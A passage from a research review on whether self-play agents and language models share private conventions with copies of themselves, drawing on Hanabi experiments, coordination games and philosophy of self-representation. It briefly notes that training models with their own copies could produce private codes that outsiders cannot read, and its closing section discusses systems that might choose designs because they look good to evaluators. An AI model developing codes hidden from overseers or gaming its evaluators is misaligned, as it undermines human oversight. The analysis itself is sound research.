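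Reliance on conventions and failure with strangers are therefore separate quantities. Level 5, for example, has a large convention gap but almost no cross-play gap.

The same measurements would be useful for an agent with a large cross-play gap, but nobody seems to have published them for an ordinary self-play agent such as SAD. The two papers on the convention gap cover people, rule-based programs and off-belief agents. The closest result is probably Foerster and colleagues' 40% estimate for BAD, but it isn't comparable because it measures information in beliefs rather than failed plays.

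An ordinary self-play agent that scores 24 with copies of itself presumably has a large convention gap with them, since literal play earns only about 21. Its gap with strangers would be more informative, because it could help separate the two explanations for failed cross-play. If unfamiliar positions merely lead the agent to play riskier cards, both the predicted and the actual failures will rise. If it misreads hints, its plays may fail more often than the literal odds predict, which would make the gap negative.

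Something similar appears in games between people and rule-based programs. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% of the plays failed, although the literal probability of failure was 72.2%. In games between two people, 22.3% of such plays failed, against a literal probability of 68.5%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of games came from different groups of players. The programs also tend to hint at playable cards, which makes the remaining cards less likely to be playable and could explain why people's plays in those games failed more often than the literal probability.

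### Other ways to find conventions

Researchers can also design a network to keep its conventions separate. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues did this in 2021 by dividing a policy into one module for the task and another for a particular partner's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal report that the partner module could be reused on new tasks. But Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, point out that the experiments covered only simple choice problems and a version of Hanabi with one colour. Because the separation was built into the network, its success doesn't show that ordinary self-play networks separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of conventions.

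Muglich and colleagues trained a second network to interpret the policies without changing them. This belief model takes one player's observations of a game and predicts that player's hidden cards. The researchers trained versions of it on games by up to 12 SAD agents, then tested them on an agent they had left out. The versions trained on several agents predicted the cards almost as accurately as a model trained on the test agent itself, even though the SAD agents averaged only 6.26 points in cross-play.

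An outsider can therefore read a private code. The model may generalise because the agents share enough habits, or it may recognise a code from earlier moves in the same game. An ordinary self-play agent lacks comparable practice because it has trained with only one code.

Understanding a partner's conventions was not enough for good play, however. Muglich and colleagues trained a new agent with six of the SAD agents, and it averaged 10.29 points with the seven others. Giving it access to the belief model's internal state raised the average to 12.36. One likely reason the score stayed low is that the belief model doesn't help the partner understand the agent.

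The belief models also gave a hint about what the codes convey. Muglich and colleagues compared predictions of a card's exact identity with predictions of whether it was playable, discardable or neither. A SAD agent's cross-play scores with the training agents were more closely related to how well a model predicted the card's use than to how well it predicted the card's identity, so the researchers infer that SAD's conventions mostly signal what to do with a card. This evidence is indirect, involves few agents, and comes from the belief model rather than the networks that choose the actions.

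A simpler measure compares agents' choices without interpreting what they mean. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had an agent play with a stranger and, at each of the stranger's turns, checked what the agent's training partner would have done. The similarity score is the share of these turns on which the two choices match. They calculated it for 900 pairings of 30 self-play agents from three training methods. For each method, the relationship between similarity and game score was almost linear, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905.

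Each agent trained with a copy of itself, so it tended to score better with a new partner the more that partner acted as the agent would have in the same position. This is expected if self-play adapts an agent to its own policy.

But a high correlation doesn't show that conventions caused the failures. Any difference in play lowers similarity, including differences in skill and harmless differences in style. Similarity is also measured in games the two partners play together, and once a game goes wrong, unfamiliar positions may make their choices diverge further.

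Cross-play scores depend on more than similarity. Yu and colleagues replaced 20% of the training partner's moves with random ones during the last fifth of training, and the average score between separate runs rose by 0.6 to 3.7 points across all three methods. Practice with an unreliable partner probably makes an agent better at coping with surprises, whatever conventions it uses.

All these methods work from behaviour or from a second network. A more direct approach would be *probing*, training a simple classifier to recover some fact from a network's internal activity. For example, a probe could test whether an agent's network encodes "my newest card is playable" after a red hint, and whether a network from another run encodes a different conclusion after the same hint. There seems to be no published study of this kind on the policy networks of Hanabi agents, so researchers can say a good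 deal about which conventions these agents follow but very little about how their networks store them.

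## Do language models share conventions with copies of themselves?

Researchers can tell a language model who its partner is and ask it what its hints mean, which they can't do with a Hanabi network. They can therefore test whether the model uses the information that its partner is a copy.

Hayler and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using nine small games. One was the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can signal with the lamp for up to 10 points or remove the barrier for a safe 5. In others, two players had to get past each other in a narrow tunnel, or cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. As *text agents*, the models read the rules, their role and what they had seen so far, then chose one move. As *code agents*, they wrote a program for both players. The agents were instructed to aim to do well with independently built partners.

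The main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Developers have released stronger ones since.

### One move at a time

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, so it could coordinate with copies of itself but not with models that interpreted the lamp differently, such as GPT-5.2.

Several other models had no code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. As Bob, Qwen3-Max still answered "cat" when the lamp was on. With a copy as Alice, this answer is a guess, and stopping would be better. To play Bob well with a copy, a model has to predict what it would have done as Alice, and Qwen3-Max got this wrong.

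One likely reason is that Alice's prompt mentions only the animal in front of her. A model that decides to "signal the animal" by turning on the lamp will do the same for a cat and a dog. To use a code, it also has to work out what it would do if it saw the other animal.

Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points, about what guessing would score. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, largely because the copy playing Alice removed the barrier about three quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the strategy that is best with a stranger. They removed the barrier as Alice, and stopped as Bob if they could see only the lamp.

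Irrelevant changes in wording also affected the models' choices. GPT models removed the barrier more often when the lamp was red or blue instead of on or off, and Qwen3-14B ended the game more often when the rules were in German.

The problems appeared in other games too, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and copies of GPT-5.2 often failed in seven of the nine. In a separate test on a reduced version of Hanabi, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that marked one playable card and one useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never hint at a useless card, a common convention among human players. It therefore played the duplicate, and the team lost its only life.

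### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Gemini's success suggested that other models might also coordinate with their copies. If a model always defaults to the same code, its copy will too, so using that code can earn the model 10 points instead of 5. Hayler and colleagues therefore added an instruction telling each model that it was playing with "an identical instance of yourself".

The models did worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned the lamp on, whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the barrier for a dog about 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of stopping.

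Giving up the safe 5 points to signal is the better choice if Bob reads the lamp correctly more than three quarters of the time. A model with a stable code could expect a copy to do so almost always, so it should signal. GPT-5.2 acted as if it had such a code, but its lamp was on for both animals, so Bob could be right only half the time.

A model can therefore act as if it had a stable convention when it doesn't. GPT-5.2 gave up a safe 5 points for a code that its own moves didn't follow. Gemini 3 Pro did nearly the reverse. In the failed game with GPT-5.2, it acknowledged in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, yet its choices were consistent enough for a copy of itself to interpret.

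The experiment doesn't show that the word "identical" caused the change, because the instruction also stressed that the game was cooperative, and no matching condition described the partner as a different model. Changing the language or the lamp colour also shifted the models' choices, so another wording might have had a different effect.

### Writing the whole strategy

A code agent writes both Alice's and Bob's rules, so it can make them fit each other. Hayler and colleagues treat each program as equivalent to one self-play training run. Each of the five models wrote six programs per game. The table shows average scores in the cat-and-dog game when Alice and Bob came from the same program, from different programs by the same model, and from programs by different models.

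| Model | Same program | Same model, another program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

On average, a program lost more than seven points when its partner was another program written by the same model. The models sampled at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, but the loss still occurred.

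The models fell into two groups, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost almost no points, while the other three often wrote programs whose codes clashed. The middle column comes from only three pairs of programs per model, so a single pair can change a score by almost seven points. A model that chose between the two codes at random would match in all three pairs one time in eight. The evidence of inconsistency is stronger, because one clash shows that a model doesn't always write the same code.

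GPT-5.2 followed a fairly consistent convention when it wrote a program but none when it chose a single move. This may be because writing a program requires a rule for both animals. A model can therefore share a convention with its copies in one format but not in another.

Many of the programs relied on ordering. Some matched the first animal in alphabetical order with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so matched the first animal with "off". In German the order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

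The same habit helped in one game, where the first player could reveal which of two cards it held by choosing action A or C. Either pairing of actions with cards would have worked, but programs usually matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, whichever model they came from. As a result, programs from different models scored 9.53 out of 10 together, the same as programs from the same model.

### Newer models and written principles

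Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models as Alice, with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows how often each one removed the barrier.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier much less often than the older GPT-5.2 had. More reasoning hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose score with copies of itself fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often played as if they shared a convention when they did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to the model with the stable code, seems to no longer use the code. It played Alice in 20 games with four partners, including a copy, and every game scored 5.

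The researchers' remedy is a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short set of principles that developers could agree on and add to every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells the model to avoid signalling codes that an equivalent code could replace and divisions of roles that the players could swap. With these principles, four models scored 5 in every cat-and-dog game, across all 16 pairings. Without them, the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7. Examples of good coordination in other games worked less reliably than the principles.

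Like off-belief learning, the principles work in this game by steering agents away from codes. They do not help agents agree on one, which lowers scores when there is time to agree. In a ten-round version of the game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast without the principles could establish a code as they played, and averaged 95.8 points out of 100. With the principles, they took the safe option every round and scored 50. At the bridge, they failed more often with the principles than without them because each waited for the other to go first.

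An automated search found a shorter version, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results further, but neither version helped in the reduced Hanabi game.

### Copies that can talk

Models that can talk to each other could simply agree on a convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both partial maps to a single model to check whether it could combine them alone. Most models did clearly worse with a copy of themselves than on their own.

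In one game, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other's coordinates because one gave the row first and the other read the column first. Both orders work equally well, so this was a clash of conventions. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the opening messages didn't reveal the problem.

Pairs of copies had about 40% lower odds of any conflict than mixed pairs of similar strength. But their conflicts were just as likely as those of mixed pairs to be about strategy or the meaning of terms rather than facts about the maze. If copies had a special advantage in sharing conventions, we would expect a smaller share of their conflicts to be about strategy or terms.

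Agents did better when one of them stated the convention. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system and the starting position, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Two weaker models, each playing with a copy of itself, did considerably better when o3 wrote just the opening message. Agents also tended to adopt the format their partner had started with. A self-play Hanabi agent has no comparable way to settle on a new code during a game.

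### Matching without self-knowledge

Copies can also make the same choice without any information about themselves. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that when language models choose a "random" number from 1 to 100, they most often choose 37, 47 and 73. Two models that both choose 37 may simply have learned the same habit from similar text.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people choose from lists of options, such as five times of the week. In one condition, participants just picked an option. In another, they tried to pick the same option as an unseen partner. The table shows how often two answers from the same group matched, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from random choice. The researchers pooled the answers of several Llama models and of two Qwen models.

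| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched much more often when they tried to, whereas the models matched almost as often without trying as when they tried. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from a lack of variety in their answers, which is also why models from the same family matched especially well. When the models reasoned about their partner, they often picked the first option on the grounds that another model would do so, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. More reasoning didn't improve the results.

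Identical habits are a handicap when partners need to choose different actions. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other player ran the same model. They scored outcomes from −1 for the worst possible to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. Several open-weight models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. But three of them, all from Google's Gemma family, scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better overall.

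Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can partly use the information that they share an identity. However, they compared the models with a theoretical equilibrium, not with the same models without that information. A model that strongly prefers one option will match its copy whether or not it is told about the shared identity.

In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game about contributing to a common fund. They contributed different amounts depending on whether the prompt described the other player as themselves or as "another AI agent". This happened in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts in each of the first two experiments. The other player in those experiments was actually a different model, so the description alone changed their behaviour. This shows that models react to being told they are playing themselves, but not that they can predict what a copy will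 do.

### Can a model predict its own choices?

A model that knows its own conventions should predict its own arbitrary choices better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts and a second model to predict the first model's answers. The first model did better, and when the researchers swapped the roles, the model predicting itself again did better.

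Other researchers have argued that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reviews this dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and concludes that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts. But Lindsey doesn't think this shows that they are aware of how they process information.

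The advantage almost disappears for broader tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with their measured behaviour. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' self-predictions matched it better (0.35). Overall, a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

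Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict their behaviour in narrow cases, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

Neither study tested conventions directly. A more direct test would be to ask a model playing Bob what it would have done as Alice for each animal, then compare its answers with its actual moves as Alice and with another model's predictions. The results for Qwen3-Max suggest that some models would do badly.

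### How prompted models differ from self-play agents

Self-play gives an agent millions of chances to match the signals it sends to the way it interprets them. Hu and colleagues' agents score so well with their own copies because training rewarded this match. The language models had no comparable training on the cat-and-dog game. They have learned from text what a lamp might mean, but nothing has forced the copy playing Alice and the copy playing Bob to agree on a meaning. Their failures with copies are therefore no evidence that self-play agents lack information about their own policies.

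The code agents are closer to self-play. Each of their programs also has two halves that fit each other and depends on an arbitrary choice between equally good codes. The resulting cross-play gap shows that private conventions can arise without trial and error, as long as one process chooses both halves together. But the convention is fixed only within each program, so the model may choose the opposite code when it writes another.

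Language models may also become more like self-play agents. Hayler and colleagues point out that developers may train models to work well with copies of themselves, for example when one model divides a task among several instances. Such training would reward instances for understanding one another, whether or not anyone else could understand them, and might produce private codes as self-play does in Hanabi.

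## Is knowledge of one's own conventions a representation of oneself?

Nobody can question a Hanabi agent about itself as they can a language model, so the claim that it represents itself has to rest on how it plays and how its designers trained it. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent does well with its own team and badly with strangers.
2. Its policy therefore holds information specific to that team's code.
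3. The team is the agent itself.
4. Such information, when it guides action, is an implicit representation.
5. To represent what is in fact oneself is to represent oneself.

Experiments can support or undermine the first three steps. The other two depend on what counts as a representation, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

### Information about a code

The first step holds for only some self-play agents, since Hanabi agents trained with high entropy do about as well with partners they didn't train with. Even where it holds, researchers have to decode the messages to show that the agents' codes are incompatible, because unfamiliar positions could also explain why cross-play fails.

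*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of clashing codes. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols at each step, and the vehicle has no other information about the goal's location. Across 25 training runs, observers and vehicles that had trained together succeeded in 98.0% of games. When the researchers paired observers with vehicles from different runs, in all 600 combinations, the success rate was 14.4%. A hand-written controller that used no messages succeeded in 24.2% of games.

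The symbols carried information about the goal's sector. A decoder fitted to one run's games recovered the sector from the symbol 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs' games, its accuracy fell to 27.1%. Even the best relabelling that Chauhan and Bera could construct to translate between runs left at least 77% of the gap. The messages mixed the goal's sector with the direction the vehicle had to steer, so a symbol-for-symbol translation between two runs may not exist.

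Still, "holds information" is a weak condition. A policy's weights determine everything it does, so anyone who has the weights can work out its conventions, just as an engineer can work out from a thermostat's wiring when it will switch on. In this sense every policy holds complete information about itself, whether or not it was trained by self-play.

The claim is interesting only because a Hanabi policy both gives hints and responds to them. Its responses could have fitted a different way of hinting, but self-play makes them fit the policy's own, much as Bob's learned values reveal how often Alice lights the lamp. The relevant information is therefore in how the agent responds, and it is about how the agent's team signals. This is only *team knowledge*, and it doesn't specify who the team is.

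### Partners that are not copies

Suppose two networks that share no weights always train together, taking turns as Alice and Bob in the cat-and-dog game. Network A happens to settle on lighting the lamp for cats, and network B on lighting it for dogs. Each learns to interpret the other's signal.

| Alice | Bob | Alice lights the lamp for | Bob's answer to a lit lamp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
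| A | B | cats | "cat" | +10 |
| B | A | dogs | "dog" | +10 |
| A | copy of A | cats | "dog" | −10 |
| B | copy of B | dogs | "cat" | −10 |

A and B always succeed with each other, but each gets every answer wrong when paired with a copy of itself. Training doesn't push A to signal the way B does, because A never has to read its own lamp. If chance determines the code for each direction separately, about half of such pairs will use the same code in both directions, and only agents in those pairs can play successfully with their copies.

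Several experiments in which agents invent their own messages have produced this pattern. In one, from *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019), two agents each see half of an image and exchange messages before choosing one of ten captions. Agents that trained together usually succeed, but an agent paired with itself does no better than chance (10%).

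In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and the pair had to pick the better tool for that fruit. Agents chose correctly in 97% of games with their training partners, but in 67% when paired with copies of themselves. Agents trained without any messages managed 88.5%, because some tools suit most fruits, so the copies would have done better to ignore each other's messages. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that each agent had developed its own idiolect, even though the two training partners had the same design and took turns in the same roles.

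In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents had to pick up the more valuable of two items at the same moment, although each could see the value of only one. They succeeded in 98.7% of games with each other and in 6.5% of games with copies of themselves. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) reports the same split in single words. Without self-play, "blue" referred to different objects depending on which agent used it.

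Agents with separate weights also fail with partners they did not train with. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained ten pairs of networks on a task in which each agent had a private state with three possible values and needed to identify its partner's. The first message from a training partner raised the receiver's probability of the right value from 33% to 80%. A message from another run's agent raised it by 0.1 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit of communication also disappeared in what they call self-pairings, though their description does not make it fully clear whether both players always came from the same run.

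*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) had reported a similar result in laser tag, where each player had its own network. Players lost between 34% and 72% of their reward when they met players from other training runs. In two games that hardly required coordination, the loss was about 2% or less. Laser tag is partly competitive, so the comparison is less direct. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) also reports that agents trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new partner.

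Failure with strangers therefore can't show by itself that an agent's information is about the agent.

An agent can learn to interpret its own signals without ever playing with a copy of itself. Suppose A, B and C train in every pairing except with copies of themselves, and none of them can tell its partners apart. A interprets B and C by the same rule, so B and C have to signal alike. B interprets A and C by the same rule, so A and C also have to signal alike. All three therefore share a code, and the rule A uses to interpret the others also fits A's own signals.

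This is roughly what happened when Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained three agents. The agents succeeded in 97.7% of games with each other and 94.4% of games with copies of themselves. With three or more agents, Graesser and colleagues found no difference in success between playing with partners and playing with copies.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged fifteen agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. Some of them ended up signalling more like an agent they had never trained with than like a neighbour. The same reasoning fits this result. An agent reads both of its neighbours, so they have to signal like each other, but neither has to signal like the agent.

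Agents in a fully connected group know a *dialect*. Each can understand itself because it happens to be one of the speakers.

In ordinary self-play, the team is the agent because the same weights fill every seat, but the network need not encode that fact. The equivalence is also not always exact. The ACHA players of Bard and colleagues shared weights, but the network also received a number identifying the player, which allowed some specialisation. In principle, one network could behave like A in the first seat and like B in the second. Its two players would have the same weights but different codes, and whether they were the same agent would depend on whether weights or codes define an agent.

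Sharing weights between speaking and listening isn't enough to make an agent understand its own messages. In *NeLLCom-X* (2024), each agent used the same word representations for both. Without self-play, the agents understood their own messages extremely poorly, even though they communicated well with their partners.

### Does a fitted response represent anything?

Suppose an agent trains only with exact copies of itself, so that its responses fit its own hints. Whether this fit is an implicit representation of the agent depends on one's theory of representation.

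Daniel Dennett's theory is among the most permissive about what counts as representation. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, but the code contained no such statement. The tendency came from many rules about other things. Dennett later used the term *tacit representation* for know-how that a system has because of how it is built, without any stored statement of it, such as a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic.

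HatBot, a Hanabi program that Bard and colleagues describe, shows how an assumption about partners can be present in this way. In the five-player game, one hint from HatBot tells all four partners what to do. Each partner has eight possible recommendations, to play or discard one of four cards, and there are eight kinds of hint, a colour or a rank given to one of four partners. HatBot numbers both from 0 to 7. If the four recommendations are 3, 5, 0 and 6, they add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number 6. The first partner sees the other three hands and works out that their recommendations are 5, 0 and 6. These add up to 11, which leaves a remainder of 3. Subtracting this from the hint number, 6, gives 3, the partner's own recommendation.

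The subtraction makes sense only if every player uses HatBot, but the program doesn't have to state this anywhere. On Dennett's view, we could fairly say that HatBot takes its partners to be HatBots, because that description helps us predict when it will go wrong. The same description could apply to a self-play network.

In 1981, Gareth Evans proposed a stricter condition, that a speaker tacitly knows what a name means only if a single state explains the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing it. His example is a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker has learned the 100 sentences separately, and another has learned the ten names and ten predicates. Both understand the same sentences, but their understanding has different causes. If the second speaker forgets a name, they stop understanding all ten sentences that contain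 it. Martin Davies developed Evans's condition in 1987.

Researchers could apply the same test to a Hanabi agent. Suppose the agent hints red when its partner's newest card is playable, and plays its own newest card after a red hint. These may be two separate habits that training has matched, or they may both come from one state that encodes "red means the newest card is playable". If retraining or damaging one habit also changed the other, a single state would be more likely.

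Level-5 off-belief agents play a colour-hinted card a turn later if someone blocks the first attempt, so several of their ways of responding to hints may share a cause. Nobody seems to have tested whether responding to hints and giving them also share a cause. The two evidently don't need to share one in agents that train with a separate partner, such as A and B, since each agent gives the lamp one meaning when lighting it and the opposite meaning when reading it.

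According to Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), an internal state is a representation when it bears some usable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and this relation helps explain how the system succeeds at tasks that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. Activity in the network after a red hint might well meet both conditions. If it rises when the newest card is playable, and this is why the agent plays the card and scores, it represents the card as playable.

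But that activity represents a card. A representation of the code would have to lie in the weights that turn the hint into the activity. These weights stay fixed from game to game and vary with the partner's code only from one training run to another, so anyone defending the argument on Shea's terms would have to explain why that is the right kind of correlation.

William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that many theories count too many things as representations. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the shot, but calling it a representation of the pull adds nothing to an explanation of how the gun works. For Ramsey, a state must function as a representation, for example by standing in for something else as a map stands in for a town. He is particularly sceptical that a neural network's weights are representations when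 they merely dispose it to give the right answers.

A key illustrates the same difficulty. Its notches carry information about a lock, since a locksmith could reconstruct the lock from them, and they affect what happens when someone turns the key. Yet few people would say that the key represents the lock. If an agent's responses fit its own hints only in this way, it has matching dispositions for giving hints and responding to them, which need not amount to a representation of itself.

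Some Hanabi programs meet Ramsey's demand more clearly. BAD uses the current policy to compute its beliefs. FireFlower, a program with hand-written rules, searches two moves ahead using a probability distribution over its partner's replies. It therefore has a component whose function is to stand in for the partner. Nobody has shown that an ordinary self-play network contains anything comparable.

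Without such evidence, it is safer to describe the ability as a *self-dependent skill*, meaning one that works only with partners who follow the agent's own policy. This term is more specific than "team knowledge" because it identifies whose policy the skill depends on, but it doesn't imply that the agent represents that policy internally.

### Representing oneself as oneself

Even if researchers found a state that stands for the code, the agent could be representing something that is in fact itself without representing it *as* itself.

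In an example from 1979, John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time round, until he realised that he was the shopper. His thoughts about the messy shopper had been about him all along, but only the thought that *he* was making the mess led him to check his own cart.

Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, gives a similar case in which an airport announcement calls John Perry to the counter at a gate, and a man gets up and goes there. To explain why he goes, we have to assume both that he understands the announcement and that he believes he is John Perry.

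David Lewis took the point further, also in 1979, with an example of two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They already know every fact about the world, so the knowledge they lack is of their own place in it.

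Self-play gives an agent no reason to make the shopper's discovery. "My partner hints red when my newest card is playable" and "I hint red when my partner's newest card is playable" are true in the same games, because one policy produces both players' hints. If an agent needed both facts, it could store them separately and score just as well as one that knew they described a single policy. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi training treats each player's partner as part of the environment, although both players share weights. Identity handshakes don't change this, because an agent that recognises its team by a certain move will accept any partner that makes the move.

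Perry later argued that the thinker can matter to a thought without appearing in it. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), he imagines people who live in Z-land and know of no weather anywhere else. When they say it is raining, the remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land. But they need no word or idea for Z-land, because all the weather they see and respond to is there.

Much everyday action is similar. A person who sees a cup within reach can pick it up without thinking about whose reach it is. The person needs no thought about themselves because the eyes that see the cup and the hand that takes it belong to the same body.

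A self-play Hanabi agent resembles a Z-lander. It always sees the game from its own seat, and its actions always affect its own turn, so it doesn't need to represent which player it is. All its partners have used one code, so it doesn't need to represent the players who use that code either. In cross-play, it is like a Z-lander who has gone abroad. Red hints now mean something else, but it responds to them as before. Its earlier success depended on its own policy, but that doesn't show that it represented the policy, since the truth of the Z-landers' remarks also depended on Z-land, which they didn't represent.

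Philosophers disagree about how far this approach goes. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* argues that self-representations are a special kind of representation with their own role in the language of thought, and describes this view as more representationalist than Perry's. The disagreement makes little difference to ordinary self-play agents, because if representing oneself takes a special kind of state, matched habits of hinting and responding are even less likely to be enough.

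Some trained agents do go further and learn to tell which message is their own. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, noise sometimes replaced a message, and an echo showed the sender the result. Speaking carried a small penalty, but the agents learned to speak up when the echo didn't match what they had meant to send. In the most demanding version, each agent saw both players' latest messages, unlabeled and in random order. Altering an agent's own message in this display raised the probability that it would speak next by 23.5 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points for altering its partner's.

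In a control version, the echo came from a different game, and the agents learned to ignore it. Their messages still raised accuracy about the partner's state by 52.5 points, compared with 54.2 points with a genuine echo. An agent can therefore use a code well without tracking which messages are its own.

Wu and Xiao also recovered the intended message from the network's internal state with perfect accuracy. This adds little evidence, because the network computes its message from that same state with a single linear layer, so their linear decoder was almost certain to succeed. The behaviour is better evidence, but an agent might produce it by comparing each message with the one it last chose, which requires remembering the message but perhaps not representing its sender.

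### Tests that could tell the difference

An agent can succeed with copies of itself and fail with strangers because of team knowledge, a shared dialect, a self-dependent skill or a self-representation. More of the usual cross-play won't distinguish these explanations. A better experiment would compare how the agent plays with copies and with equally familiar partners that are not copies.

One test would be to train an agent half the time with copies of itself and half the time with a second network that has its own weights. If the agent relied on its partner being itself, it should do better with the copies. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues ran a similar test. They drew both players at random from two agents, so an agent sometimes played with a copy of itself. The agents succeeded in the same share of games, 96.8%, with each other as with copies. Sharing weights gave no visible advantage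 once the agents had trained with both kinds of partner. There seems to be no such test in Hanabi, where the conventions are more elaborate.

Agents with equal scores could still interpret a partner's hints in different ways. An agent might have learned what its partner's hints mean, or it might work out what it would have meant by the same hint. To distinguish these, researchers could freeze the partner and retrain only how the agent gives hints, so that it uses blue where it used to use red. The partner's red hints would still mean the same thing. An agent with separate habits for giving and reading hints should still respond correctly, while one that consults its own policy should begin to misread its partner.

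Retraining part of a network can disturb the rest, so the experiment would need a control in which the agent learns an unrelated change of the same size. If only the change in hinting made the agent worse at interpreting hints, that would be good evidence that it uses information about its own behaviour to interpret others. It would also satisfy Evans's condition, since one state would explain both how the agent gives hints and how it interprets them, but it would not show that the agent represents that behaviour as its own.

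To test for self-representation, researchers could build an artificial version of Perry's supermarket. Several agents move round a shop, and each sees the whole floor from above, with every agent shown as an identical dot. In each game, one agent chosen at random leaks sugar, and the team loses points until that agent stops to close its sack. An agent that represented only "the one who is leaking" might chase the right dot for ever. To solve the task, an agent would have to find out which dot it was, perhaps by moving and seeing which dot moved with it, and then act on the answer, which a Hanabi player never has to do.

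### Narrow AI without models of people or of itself

The distinction matters for proposals to make AI safer by limiting what it models. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more research on systems that don't model people. One reason they gave is that people could check such a system's work more independently. If the system has no model of its evaluators, a design that looks good to them is less likely to have been chosen for that reason.

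Evan Hubinger discussed a related idea, STEM AI, in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it wasn't representing anything else.

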